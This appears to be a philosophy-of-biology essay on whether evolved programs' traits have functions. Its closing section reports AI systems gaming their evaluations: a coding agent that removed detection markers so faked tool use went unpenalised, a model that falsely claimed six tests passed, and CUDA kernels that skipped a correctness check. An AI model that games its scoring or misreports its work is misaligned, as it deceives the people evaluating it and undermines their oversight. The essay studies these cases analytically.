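Ofria was studying evolution at high mutation rates. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* summarizes related experiments by Wilke and colleagues, in which slow replicators beat faster ones when mutations were frequent, because the slow ones' genomes tolerated mutations better. To study this tolerance separately from the benefits of performing tasks, Ofria had to keep replication rates from improving.

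Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms in Avida from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the rest. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise.

Ofria found that the test environment gave every mutant the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They seemed not to replicate in the test, so they passed, because Avida removed only mutants that replicated faster than their parents. In the normal environment the numbers varied, so the same organisms performed their tasks and replicated quickly. This could take very little code. If an organism halted whenever ten particular binary digits matched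 the test numbers, evenly distributed random inputs would trigger it only about once in 1,024 times.

Ofria gave a slightly different account to Discover (2005), in which the organisms stopped processing numbers when tested. An organism that did only this would lose its rewards and look about as slow as an ancestor that had never earned them, whereas one that stopped replicating would look dead, but either would pass the test. Ofria joked that the organisms had said "Let's play dead", but they needed only code that responded to certain numbers differently from others.

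He then made the test inputs vary as randomly as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster than its parent in the normal environment.

Half of these mutants die immediately, so it isn't obvious that this is an advantage. The table shows what happens to 100 new mutants of each kind, assuming that an ordinary organism leaves one descendant per round and one that performs a task leaves two.

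| How often the mutant performs the task | Number that pass the test | Average descendants per round | Size of the line after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Half the time | 50 | 1.5 | 123 |
| Always | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last column depends on how often the survivors' descendants are tested. Avida tested only copies with new mutations, and I assume these are one in five, as in the 2003 study. If half of those fail, the survivors' line loses a tenth of its copies each round and grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. It grows from 50 to 68, then 91, then 123, overtaking the ordinary organisms in the third round.

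If Avida had tested every newborn, the factor would have been 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the line would have died out. With a reward that doubles the number of descendants, performing the task half the time leaves more descendants only if fewer than two-thirds of copies are tested. With a reward that quadruples the number of descendants, the line grows even if every newborn is tested, because the factor is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25.

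Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, during the experiment, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer escape removal by behaving differently in a separate test.

Lehman and colleagues compare the test to a predator. The comparison suggests that the function of halting is to escape removal, just as the function of playing dead may be to help an animal escape a predator. This conclusion holds only if selection really took place in Avida and favoured halting because it had this effect.

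### Is this evolution or only a picture of it?

Robert Pennock, a philosopher on the Avida team, told Discover that Avida "is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it". His reason is that the organisms replicate, mutate and compete, which literally meets Dennett's three conditions for evolution. A genome is a pattern in the computer's memory, the organism produces a second, similar pattern, and some patterns overwrite others.

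Pennock's argument in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) is more qualified. A simulation always captures some relevant properties of a thing and leaves out others. Which properties are relevant depends on our purposes, so the border between a simulation and a real instance can shift with context. Avida simulates the evolution of living things in one sense and is an instance of evolution in another. In *Digital Evolution* (2003), O'Neill quotes the microbiologist Richard Lenski as saying, similarly, that Avida provides both an instance and a model of evolution. A mouse with a tumour can likewise be a model of human cancer and have cancer itself.

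A common objection to claims of this kind is that a simulation of evolution contains no actual evolution, just as simulated rain doesn't get anything wet.

Some simulations only represent selection. A program could store the share of a population that has some trait, multiply it by an advantage the programmer had chosen, and print the new share, without anything in the program reproducing. Avida, by contrast, contains organisms that reproduce. Lenski and colleagues set the rewards, but how much each mutation helped or harmed depended on what it did to a particular genome when the organism ran.

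Rain also has to consist of water, whereas selection does not require any particular material. In this respect it is more like addition, since a simulated calculator that gives the right sums really does add.

The rain objection is also partly right about algorithms with an explicit fitness function. Sims's tall creatures did not really fall, because there was no real ground and nothing had any weight. But his program really did copy their instructions because of what it had calculated about their falls, so the selection was real. The function of a tall body in that experiment is therefore to produce a simulated fall, and the function of the robots' vibration is to produce simulated free energy. This is enough for a bug to be part of the environment in which selection takes place.

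Another objection is that the programmer supplies the replication. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray makes this complaint about most simulations of evolution, in which the simulator mutates, selects and copies candidates that cannot copy themselves. He built Tierra, which later inspired Avida, partly to avoid this. He argues that selection can go beyond criteria the programmer chose in advance only if organisms copy themselves. In Tierra, parasites evolved that exploited other organisms, then organisms immune to them, and then parasites that got around the immunity.

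This objection applies fully to Sims's creatures and GenProg's patches, but only partly to Avida. People wrote Avida's first organism and its simulated processors, but the organisms copy themselves, and a mutation can stop them from doing so.

Ray's argument is a good reason to expect more surprising results from organisms that copy themselves, but a weaker reason to deny functions to candidates that don't. A virus relies on a cell to copy it, yet its protein coat still has a function. Millikan's definition allows functions in things that rely on something else to copy them, but Neander's requires natural selection. Avida more plausibly meets that requirement than Feldt's system does, although Ofria's removal of fast mutants resembles a breeder's culling.

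The biologist Francisco Ayala raised a third objection when he told O'Neill, "Computers can give you only what you put in". If he is right, the results of these experiments merely reflect the programmers' choices. This would apply to both Avida and algorithms with a fitness function.

Everything in Avida follows from its code and its random numbers, but that doesn't make halting Ofria's choice, since he was trying to prevent the faster replication that halting made possible. Nobody chose the bugs in early versions either. Chris Adami, the physicist who started Avida, recalls that they sent evolution in strange directions overnight.

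Ayala's doubt has more force when someone uses Avida to draw conclusions about living things. Huneman argues that such simulations can provide only candidate explanations for natural patterns, because in nature the processes they isolate are tangled up with many others. The biologist Paul Rainey thinks Avida leaves out most of the ecological interactions that shape selection in his bacteria. *The Nature Institute's Digital Evolution?* criticizes Adami for hoping to learn about the evolution of living creatures from programs with variation, inheritance and selection.

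All three could be right even if there is real selection in Avida. Whether halting has a function depends on what happened to Ofria's organisms, not on whether bacteria would do the same. (A critic can also accept that the selection was real and complain that the theory is too generous with functions, since it may assign them even to clay crystals.)

### What the 2003 study could check

Biologists usually have to infer what past selection favoured from fossils and living descendants. In Avida, they can record every ancestor, edit its genome and rerun evolution. Lenski and colleagues did all three to find out how a complex ability evolves.

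They studied the ability to perform EQU, an operation that compares two 32-digit binary numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match and a 0 elsewhere. Only one of the 26 available instructions performs a logical operation, and an organism has to use it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

Each of 50 populations started with 3,600 copies of an organism that could replicate but could not perform any of the nine rewarded operations. The populations then evolved for about 16,000 generations, where a generation is the time the original organism took to replicate. The EQU operation evolved in 23 of the 50 populations.

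The researchers also ran 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. EQU evolved in none of them, even though they tried more genomes on average (about 21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million). In a third set of runs, the researchers withheld the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler operations. They ran ten populations for each of the 36 possible combinations, and EQU evolved in 124 of the 360. Selection for simpler operations therefore made EQU much more likely, but no particular operation or pair was essential.

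#### Removing instructions

Lenski and colleagues closely studied one population in which the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. They replaced each instruction in turn with one that did nothing, and EQU disappeared in 35 of the 60 cases. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also needed for simpler operations, which suggests that EQU evolved by reusing older code.

Removing one instruction at a time can miss instructions that matter. In another population, an organism seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, fewer than the researchers' own shortest program. Its genome contained some redundant code, so the test missed some of the instructions that contributed.

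Removing an instruction shows only its causal-role function. Its proper function depends on whether having the same effect helped its ancestors leave more copies.

#### Tracing ancestors

The complete ancestry provides much of this information. In the same population, EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only steps where an offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of these 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it.

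The mutation just before the one that produced EQU was one of the most harmful. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, one of the easiest operations, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome. But when Lenski and colleagues reversed this mutation in the organism that first performed EQU, it lost EQU, so that organism needed the harmful mutation to perform EQU.

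The two mutations could succeed together because together they quadrupled the organism's reward, ignoring changes in how efficiently it copied itself. Losing NAND halved the reward. The next mutation added EQU, which multiplied the reward by 32, but also removed the operation AND, and losing AND divided the reward by 4. The combined effect was ½ × 32 ÷ 4 = 4.

The researchers also asked whether the mutations that produced EQU in the 23 populations would have been beneficial without the reward for EQU. Twenty were beneficial only because of the reward. They would otherwise have been harmful, because most of them damaged other operations or slowed replication. The other three would have been beneficial anyway, so their spread is weaker evidence of selection for EQU.

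Experimenters can also block a whole class of mutations, much as Ofria tried to do. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013), Covert, Lenski and colleagues prevented harmful mutations in some populations and left others unrestricted. The unrestricted populations ended up fitter, because some harmful mutations made later improvements possible.

### Was halting selected for escaping removal?

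Similar methods could test the claim about Ofria's organisms. An experimenter could start by removing the instructions that make an organism halt. If halting helps only by getting organisms past the test, the edited organism should replicate just as well in the normal environment, but the test should now reveal its speed and Avida should remove it. If the edit also damages normal replication, those instructions do something else, and selection may have favoured them for that.

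The ancestry would show whether this effect mattered in the past. Halting helps only a mutant that replicates faster than its parent, because other mutants pass the test anyway. The code for halting may therefore have arisen first and spread by chance, until a later mutation made one of its carriers faster. In that case, on Millikan's definition, the code would have gained the function of escaping removal only after a fast organism had survived the test by halting and passed the code on.

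To find that point, the experimenter could take each ancestor that passed the test, remove its halting code and test it again. The earliest to fail this second test would be the first that halting had saved. A record of the mutants that Avida removed would also help, since a list of survivors wouldn't show what happened to equally fast organisms without the halting code.

Repeated runs would help to rule out coincidence. The experimenter could start many populations from the same organism and compare three conditions:

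- Avida tests mutants with fixed inputs and removes the fast ones.
- Avida tests mutants with the same inputs but removes none of them.
- Avida tests mutants with the same inputs and removes the same number, chosen at random.

If halting evolved because it helped organisms escape removal, it should become common only in the first condition. If it became just as common in the second, it would probably be a by-product of something else. The third condition is for checking whether deaths can produce halting regardless of which mutants die.

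Detecting a large effect would not require many runs. If halting evolved in all five runs of the first condition and in none of the five runs of the second, the probability of a split this extreme by chance would be 1 in 252.

Ofria's change to random inputs was a partial check of this kind. Once the inputs varied, halting in response to particular numbers no longer protected fast organisms, and organisms that performed tasks only some of the time did well instead. But he made the change to repair his experiment rather than to compare conditions, and Lehman and colleagues report no runs without removal or tests with the halting code taken out. Selection still very likely favoured halting because it let organisms escape removal, since halting is so specific to the test and would be useless or harmful anywhere else.

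The case is a little weaker for the organisms that performed tasks half the time, because an unreliable ability might just be an early stage in the evolution of a reliable one. Running Avida without removing fast mutants would distinguish the two explanations, since organisms that always performed the task should then replace those that performed it half the time. If the unreliable organisms lasted only in runs where Avida removed fast mutants, their unreliability would have been helping them survive the test.

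## Carbon atoms placed on a single point

Ofria's organisms ran instructions and copied themselves, so it is fairly natural to ask what their traits were for. In a project by the computer scientist William Punch, the candidates were only lists of positions for carbon atoms, and the winning list put every atom in the same place. Under the selected-effects theory, that overlap seems to qualify as having a function as readily as a heart does. A critic can take this as evidence that the theory's standard for functions is too loose.

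### Three absurd winners

Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new structures like the buckyball, a hollow cage of sixty carbon atoms. Stable structures have low energy, so the physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the algorithm favoured arrangements with low energy under that model. Lehman and colleagues report that when the algorithm put the atoms on a single point, the physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model did not cover that case. The physicists changed the model to prevent overlap, but the next winning arrangements broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

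Lehman and colleagues cite no paper for this story and do not describe the model, but an invented formula of a common type shows how such a thing could happen. For two atoms at distance r, suppose that:

energy = 1000e^(−6r) − 1/r⁶

The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. The atoms settle at a distance of 1.9, where the energy is about −0.01. At 0.7 the energy is 6.5, so the atoms push each other apart. But at 0.5 it is −14, and at 0.2 it is about −15,000. Physicists who start with separate atoms and move them in small steps will never get past this energy barrier and may never notice the negative energies at shorter distances. A genetic algorithm that places atoms at random can start with atoms already inside the barrier. A pile of 10 atoms has 45 close pairs and a pile of 60 has 1,770. Each new atom improves the score by more than the last, so selection could build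 the pile one atom at a time.

The second case comes from a contest at the 1990 International Lens Design Conference. According to Lambda Research's *MQUARTET.LEN*, contestants had to design a system with a focal length of 100 millimetres from four pieces of one type of glass. The top five of the 44 entries were essentially the same, which suggested that nobody could do better. Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007), in *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, present an evolved design that focused light into a spot 23 per cent smaller than the best entry's. It was also 23 metres long. (Selection does not deserve all the credit, because Gagné and colleagues combined their evolutionary algorithm with a standard method for making local improvements.)

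Lehman and colleagues say that one lens in the system was over 20 metres thick and that the design was twice as good as the human ones. The factor of two seems to belong to another evolved lens, which Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005) compared with an expert's design in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*. This time the rules limited the length to 44 millimetres, but the scoring ignored how hard the lens would be to make. Thibault and colleagues simulated 20 copies of each design with small manufacturing errors. On average, the errors enlarged the expert design's spot by 300 per cent and the evolved design's by 850 per cent, which more than cancelled the evolved design's advantage.

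In the third case, the candidates were maps of underground rock. Geologists set off an explosion, record the echoes and try to work out how fast sound travels through each part of the rock. Schoenauer and Sebag's *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification* describes an algorithm that represented each map as a list of points, each with its own speed. Every spot underground took the speed of the nearest point. To combine two parents, the program drew a random line across both maps and swapped the points on one side.

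The program scored maps with a quick test that geologists trusted. If a map is right, the echoes line up horizontally after processing, so maps that lined them up scored higher. The team had generated the echoes from an artificial map, so it knew the answer, yet some absurd maps scored better than the true one. Schoenauer and Sebag mention one with slow rock between two very fast layers, which a first-year student would have rejected. Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues (1999), in *Evolutionary Algorithms as fitness function debuggers*, quote a saying among practitioners that if a fitness function has a bug, the algorithm will find it.

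Comparing predicted echoes with recorded ones gave more sensible maps but took far longer. The team therefore alternated, using the quick test for five to ten generations and the slow one for two to five. The best maps then had an average error of about 12 per cent.

### What the function would belong to

Punch's program copied only lists of numbers, so no real atoms overlapped, and the selected-effects theory does not imply that carbon atoms have a function. If the overlap has a function, that function belongs to the lists and is to make the energy formula return a very low number.

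The same is true of the lens. The algorithm copied a design, and anyone who ground 20 metres of glass to match it would do so for their own reasons, which might give the glass a derived function. The rock maps are different because they describe something that already exists and can therefore be wrong about it. Under the quick test, selection favoured maps that lined up the echoes, and a perfectly accurate map could lose to a less accurate one, which is a reason to doubt that the maps' function is to be accurate.

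Garson defines functions as activities. A list of atom positions does nothing, and neither did Krcah's motionless towers, but lowering the calculated energy can count as an activity in the same broad sense as holding weight high up.

It is harder to accept that a list of atom positions can malfunction. Suppose a mutation moves one atom away from the shared point. The new list scores worse than its parent, and on the selected-effects theory its positions fail to do what they are supposed to do. But it is hard to see what is wrong with the list, especially since it is now slightly closer to describing a possible molecule.

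### Crystals, ball bearings and rocks

Critics give similar examples that don't involve computers. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) reports Mark Bedau's argument that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection under certain conditions. They would then have functions, but nobody thinks a crystal is defective if it doesn't split in two. Kenneth Schaffner's machine, which duplicates the ball bearings that fall into its gaps and so fills up with smooth ones, raises the same problem. Both examples are problems for Millikan's definition as well as Garson's, because crystals and bearings get copied. Neander's fuller definition can exclude them because it mentions genes.

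Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because of their hardness. But hardness is not *for* resisting erosion, and a hard rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. This example is a problem only for theories of function that do not require copying.

Garson says he takes these cases seriously because of how biologists talk, not because of his own intuitions. A theoretical definition of function should roughly fit the things biologists attribute functions to. They attribute functions to hearts, jealousy and the V-formation of flying birds, but not to rocks, clouds or hurricanes. Artifacts are the only inanimate things they make an exception for.

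Punch's lists are artifacts of a sort, so perhaps a genetic algorithm differs from Schaffner's machine in some way that matters.

| | Schaffner's machine | A genetic algorithm like Punch's |
|---|---|---|
| What it copies | ball bearings | lists of atomic positions |
| Source of differences | the original bearings | a random start, then new mutations |
| What leads to copying | falling into a gap | a low calculated energy |
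| Why it sorts this way | an accident of design | the physicists wanted stable structures |
| What spreads | smoothness | overlap |

Mutation makes the biggest practical difference between the machine and a genetic algorithm. The machine can only multiply the smoothest bearings it started with, whereas a genetic algorithm can build something new. But it would be easy to add mutation to the machine. If each copy came out a little rougher or smoother than the original, the bearings could become smoother than any in the first batch. They would still be ball bearings that happen to fit into gaps, and I doubt that anyone who denied them a function before would change their mind.

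The physicists' purpose does not distinguish the cases either. They had a reason to reward low energy but no reason to reward overlap. Overlap spread because of an oversight, which was about as accidental as the shape of the gaps. So anyone who denies that smoothness has a function should also deny that overlap has one, unless the competition between candidates differs between the cases.

### What makes a collection a population

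Garson first answered the beach example by arguing that selection takes place in populations, whose members must affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. How fast one rock wears away does not affect the others, so the rocks are not a population and their hardness has no function.

Neander replied with the example of a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves. Garson then required each member to interact with many others, not just its neighbours. That excluded the pile, but critics soon suggested cases where rocks do interact widely. The philosopher Peter Schulte (not the Schulte who worked on assembly code) proposed a rockfall, and Brandon Conley proposed a rock tumbler, a rotating drum for polishing stones.

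Conley concluded that Garson should have kept the requirement of copying. Garson's core argument for dropping it is that the theory explains just as much without it, so the requirement is an arbitrary restriction. One of his examples is nerve connections, which last or disappear without being copied. Conley thinks Millikan's derived functions already cover them. That seems right, but it doesn't help with the bearings or the crystals, as Garson points out, or with Punch's lists.

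Pierrick Bourrat objected that Garson had picked one definition of "population" out of several. Biologists also speak of the wolf population of Idaho, meaning just the wolves that live there. Richard Lewontin counted it as natural selection when two strains of bacteria multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. Suppose one strain doubles every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After an hour, one cell of the first has become eight and one of the second has become four, so the fast strain has gone from half of the total to two-thirds. Under Garson's requirement, whatever makes that strain fast has gained no function from this.

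Garson answers that functions are supposed to be facts about the world, independent of anybody's interests. An investigator can choose to study the wolves of northern Idaho or those of all North America, but can't choose which wolves affect each other. This is a good reason to reject populations defined by place. It is a weaker reply to Lewontin's bacteria, because the test tube is a physical boundary that doesn't depend on the investigator's interests. If the sugar in the tube begins to run out, the bacteria start to affect each other and the fast strain's trait can gain a function, although the trait was already spreading for the same reason an hour earlier.

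Garson changed his theory in response to an objection from Schulte, who argued that the members of a population have to compete, in the sense that one harms another's chances *by* doing what improves its own. When two mice race for a food pellet, the faster one leaves the slower one hungry by eating it. But a hard rock that grinds down a soft one gains nothing, and it wears down a little too.

Garson thinks this is nearly right but still too broad. An animal that fouls a pool by drinking from it helps itself and harms others, but it isn't competing with them. He says the important thing is that the animals use the same resources. He also sees no reason to exclude cooperation, as when one animal helps another reach the pool. In his revised definition, a population is a collection of individuals of the same type that affect each other's chances of lasting, surviving or reproducing because each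 one's use of some common resource affects the others' ability to use it. This excludes rocks in a tumbler, which share no such resource.

### Competing for a place among the parents

Whether the revision also excludes Punch's lists depends on whether a place among the parents is a common resource. Suppose four lists have energies of −1,000, −9, −8 and −6, and the algorithm makes only the two with the lowest energies into parents, so each list that gets a place keeps another out. The list at −1,000, which has the overlapping atoms, and the list at −9 become parents. If the first list's atoms had not overlapped and it had scored −5, the list at −8 would have been a parent instead.

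A list can *use* a place even though the program assigns it. A seed that lands on the only bare patch of soil also does nothing to get there, but it still keeps other seeds out. Competition for parent places therefore meets Garson's requirement, and so does competition for room in Avida.

A small change to the algorithm reverses the result. Suppose the program instead copies every list with an energy below −7, however many there are. It copies the lists at −1,000, −9 and −8, and the overlap does not stop the other two from being copied. The first list is still copied because of the overlap, since it would have scored −5 without it. On Millikan's definition, the overlap in the copies has a function under either rule. On Garson's revised theory, it has one only under the original rule, at least until memory runs out. Most genetic algorithms keep their population at a fixed size, so the difference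 rarely arises, but it is hard to believe that the existence of a function depends on a population limit.

Garson's revision excludes the rocks, which were a problem for him in particular, but it probably doesn't exclude the bearings or the crystals, which were a problem for everyone. He does not test it on either. If Schaffner's machine has fewer gaps than smooth bearings, each bearing in a gap keeps another out, so smoothness has a function under the revision. Crystals growing in the same solution also compete, because they take dissolved minerals from each other.

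Bourrat also suggested allowing rocks to have functions and treating them as uninteresting cases. That is easier to accept for Punch's lists than for rocks. The function would explain why the lists came to have overlapping atoms, and it would determine what counts as failure. Selected-effects theorists asked only that much of a proper function, although nothing would be worse off if the lists failed.

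### Functions that serve an organism

*Rethinking Functions* (Dong and Piccinini 2024) defends the goal-contribution account, on which a trait's functions are its regular contributions to the organism's biological goals, such as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Pumping is a function of the heart because it keeps the animal alive. On this account, rocks, crystals, ball bearings and lists of positions have no functions because they are not parts of organisms, and this result doesn't depend on defining a population.

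The account has other advantages. In *Teleological Functions* (2021), Piccinini points out that we usually don't know a trait's history of selection and perhaps never could, yet we know what many organs do for their owners. (He developed an earlier version of the account with Corey Maley and Garson.) On this account, the heart of a living person's accidental double would have a function, and so would a useful new trait in the first mutant to have it, even before that mutant had descendants.

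On the organizational account, a trait has a function if it helps maintain a system that in turn produces the trait. The heart keeps the body alive, and the body builds and repairs the heart. Defenders say that this account, like the selected-effects theory, explains why the heart is there, but does so by how the present organism works. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax it burns, but it has no functions because it does not make distinct parts that do different jobs.

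García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, argue that selected-effects theorists have the relation between function and selection backwards. One argument for this is that selection acts on things that already work. Some early heart had to pump before selection could favour pumping, so it seems odd to say that pumping became its function only afterwards. A selected-effects theorist can accept this order of events but still reserve the word "function" for the later stage, because before any selection nothing distinguishes a function from a lucky accident.

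Another account of function still relies on past selection but gives organisms a larger part in it. It holds that organisms help determine which traits are useful to them, for instance by moving to a new habitat, so the environment does not do all the selecting. On this account, not every evolved trait needs a function to explain it. Punch's lists would be poor candidates for functions, since they did nothing to shape the conditions under which the program scored them.

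| Trait | Garson's revised theory | Goal-contribution account | Organizational account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in Punch's lists | yes, if parent places are limited | no | no |
| Smoothness of Schaffner's bearings | yes, if gaps are limited | no | no |
| Hardness of rocks in a tumbler | no | no | no |
| Halting in Ofria's organisms | yes | yes, if they are organisms with goals | doubtful |
| Heart of an accidental double | no | yes | yes, once the body maintains it |

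Halting is a doubtful case of proper function on the organizational account because Ofria's organisms copied their code into other cells but did nothing to maintain the original, which was preserved by the computer's memory.

### The selectionists' reply

In *Selection is Inescapable*, Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi answer that the goal-contribution account has problems because it ignores selection. One problem is explaining malfunction. Suppose a disease leaves most people blind. Their eyes no longer regularly contribute to survival, so the account seems to imply that seeing is no longer the function of human eyes and that blind eyes are not defective. A defender can also count what eyes contributed before the disease, but then the function depends on history.

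Another difficulty is explaining why survival and reproduction count as goals when other things organisms regularly do, such as giving off heat and eventually dying, do not. Selected-effects theorists can say that past organisms left descendants by surviving and reproducing, not by dying. On the organizational account, survival is a goal because an organism that stops maintaining itself ceases to exist. Reproduction is harder to explain this way. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so a salmon's reproductive organs hardly help to maintain that salmon. One can widen the system to include parents and offspring, but a lineage whose traits persist because they help to produce more of it is close to what Millikan describes.

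Evolved programs also make it harder to say what counts as an organism. If being copied counts as reproduction, then overlap contributed to the reproduction of Punch's lists, and a goal-contribution theorist must explain why the lists had no goals. The obvious reason is that they are not alive. That settles the carbon case but leaves Avida's organisms in dispute, because their defenders and critics disagree about how lifelike a program must be before its reproduction counts as a goal.

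Hundertmark and colleagues propose a compromise that combines contributions to goals with selection. In one simple version, a trait has a function only if selection favoured it for contributing to an organism's goals. Hearts would keep their function, while the crystals, the bearings and the carbon would have none. But Feldt's controllers and GenProg's patches would also have no direct functions, however long they evolved. A patch could still be for repairing software, because its users want it to be. The trick of returning an empty list would have no function, even though it was there for the same kind of reason as a zebra's stripes.

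## Programs evolved with a language model proposing the changes

In almost every system described so far, the changes were random, and the scoring determined which ones were kept. In some newer evolutionary algorithms, a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text and code) rewrites the parent instead. The model can use a description of the goal, and sometimes the scoring code itself, so it may propose an exploit because the exploit would score well. Such an exploit comes from something like design as well as from selection, and it isn't obvious that the selected-effects theory still applies to it.

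### An agent that removed its markers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software. In this system, the agents also edit their own code. The language model stays the same, but the code around it evolves, such as the tools for viewing and editing files.

The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the new system makes a change and then tests it. It starts with an archive of one agent and repeats four steps:

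- It picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of being the parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
- The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and edits a copy of its code to add it.
- The system scores the new agent on a set of programming tasks.
- It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code. Otherwise it discards it.

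After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from a standard benchmark, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. The agents could not change the system's rule for picking parents. An agent that could rewrite the rule might become a parent without scoring well. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor to this system. Its main experiments also kept the rule fixed, but some preliminary experiments let the system improve it.

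The exploit appeared in a smaller experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve an agent that prevented the language model from faking tool use. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a fake record of using a tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code put markers in the log. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent got a low score. The best possible score was 2.

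Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2, but the model still produced fake records. The last change to the agent's code had removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect them, although the instructions said to leave the markers alone. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, reports that this happened "in some cases", so agent 114 may not have been the only one. The researchers caught the exploit because the archive records every change. They had already hidden the scoring functions from the agents because they had found that exploits were more frequent when agents could see the functions.

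### Fast programs that skipped the check

Sakana AI had run into a similar problem with its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. A kernel must give the same results as a reference program, and faster kernels score higher. The company announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had cheated the evaluation. Sakana AI then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

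When *EvoEngineer* (2025) re-tested the released kernels, the speed-up fell from 1.13 to 0.82, which means that they were typically slower than the code they were supposed to replace. The number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. (The higher figures came from scripts that Sakana AI had not published, so the comparison is only rough.)

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) responded with a stricter benchmark that tests kernels on more varied inputs and starting conditions. They also used language models to screen out faulty kernels before running them. On the older benchmark, their new system's average speed-up fell from 3.13 to 1.49 once they excluded the tasks with loopholes.

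Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which also uses language models to rewrite programs, has found loopholes in the scoring of mathematical problems. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Some constraints, such as a rule that a function must never be negative, apply to infinitely many points, but a scoring program can check only some of them. For example, a program that checks only multiples of 0.1 would accept the function −sin²(10πx), which is zero at those points but falls to −1 halfway between them.

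### Did the model foresee the score?

The change that produced agent 114 replaced the markers with a "structured format", the term used in a code comment. A programmer might make the same change just to tidy up the log. The agent could not see the scoring functions either, although the instruction to leave the markers alone was a hint that they mattered.

On the other hand, exploits were more frequent when agents could see the scoring functions. This suggests that the model proposed at least some exploits because of what the scoring code contained, since seeing the code should have made little difference if its proposals were blind to how the scoring worked. The evidence is limited, because Zhang and colleagues give no figures. Also, if the agents could edit the functions they saw, even random edits might sometimes have broken them.

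For the selected-effects theory, it doesn't matter much whether this counts as foresight. Biologists call variation blind, or undirected, when a change is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. A model trained on a lot of good code may propose useful changes without predicting any score, and its proposals are not blind whether or not it predicts scores. Blind variation can still be uneven. For instance, GenProg took new statements only from the program it was repairing, but it did not favor statements that would make the program pass the tests.

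### What selection requires of variation

The standard conditions for natural selection do not require variation to be random. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* notes this about Richard Lewontin's version of the conditions, and adds that selection can work even if new variations tend towards useful traits.

The Price equation shows how directed variation and selection can work together. Suppose a tenth of a population has an exploit, and each member with it leaves twice as many offspring as each member without it. With exact copying, the exploit's share rises from 0.100 to 0.182. If a language model also adds the exploit to 30 per cent of the offspring that would otherwise lack it, the share rises to 0.427. Selection accounts for 0.082 of this increase, and the model's proposals, which belong in the equation's second term, account for the other 0.245.

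In this generation, about 43 per cent of the programs with the exploit inherited it from parents that were copied more because of it. On Millikan's definition, the exploit has a direct function in those programs. It has none in the other 57 per cent, where the model has only just added it. The exploit can therefore have a function even when variation is directed, but many programs have the exploit without the function.

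It also weakens the explanation that the function provides. In this example, the exploit would reach 37 per cent of the population in one generation even if it had no effect on reproduction, and it will become common if the model keeps proposing it. Christie and colleagues complain that a function can explain very little about how common a trait is, and their complaint would then apply with some force.

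Some philosophers hold that natural selection also requires that nobody guides it towards an intended outcome and that variation is random with respect to what is useful. The evolution of these agents would then not count as natural selection, so on Neander's definition their traits would have no functions. But whether this condition is met makes no difference to what happens after the change. Two identical agents might both lack the markers, one because of a random deletion and the other because a model had read the scoring code. If both score 2 and have the same number of children for that reason, it would be strange for the lack of markers to have a function in only one family. Millikan's definition treats both families alike, because it depends on why the trait was copied, not on where it first came from.

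Still, blind variation seemed important for a good reason. Darwin's theory is impressive because it explains how good design can arise without a designer, and it explains much less if the variations are already well designed. The Dutch biologist Hugo de Vries called natural selection "only a sieve", since something else has to produce a trait before selection can favour it. *Evolution and Natural Selection* replies that selection makes the early stages of a complex trait more common, which gives later mutations more chances to complete it, and the evolution of the eye depended on this.

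The chapter concedes that this reply doesn't work for traits that can arise in a single step on any background. Removing the markers took only one edit, so selection probably did little to make it possible. The removal could still acquire a function later, as with the overflow in Feldt's controllers.

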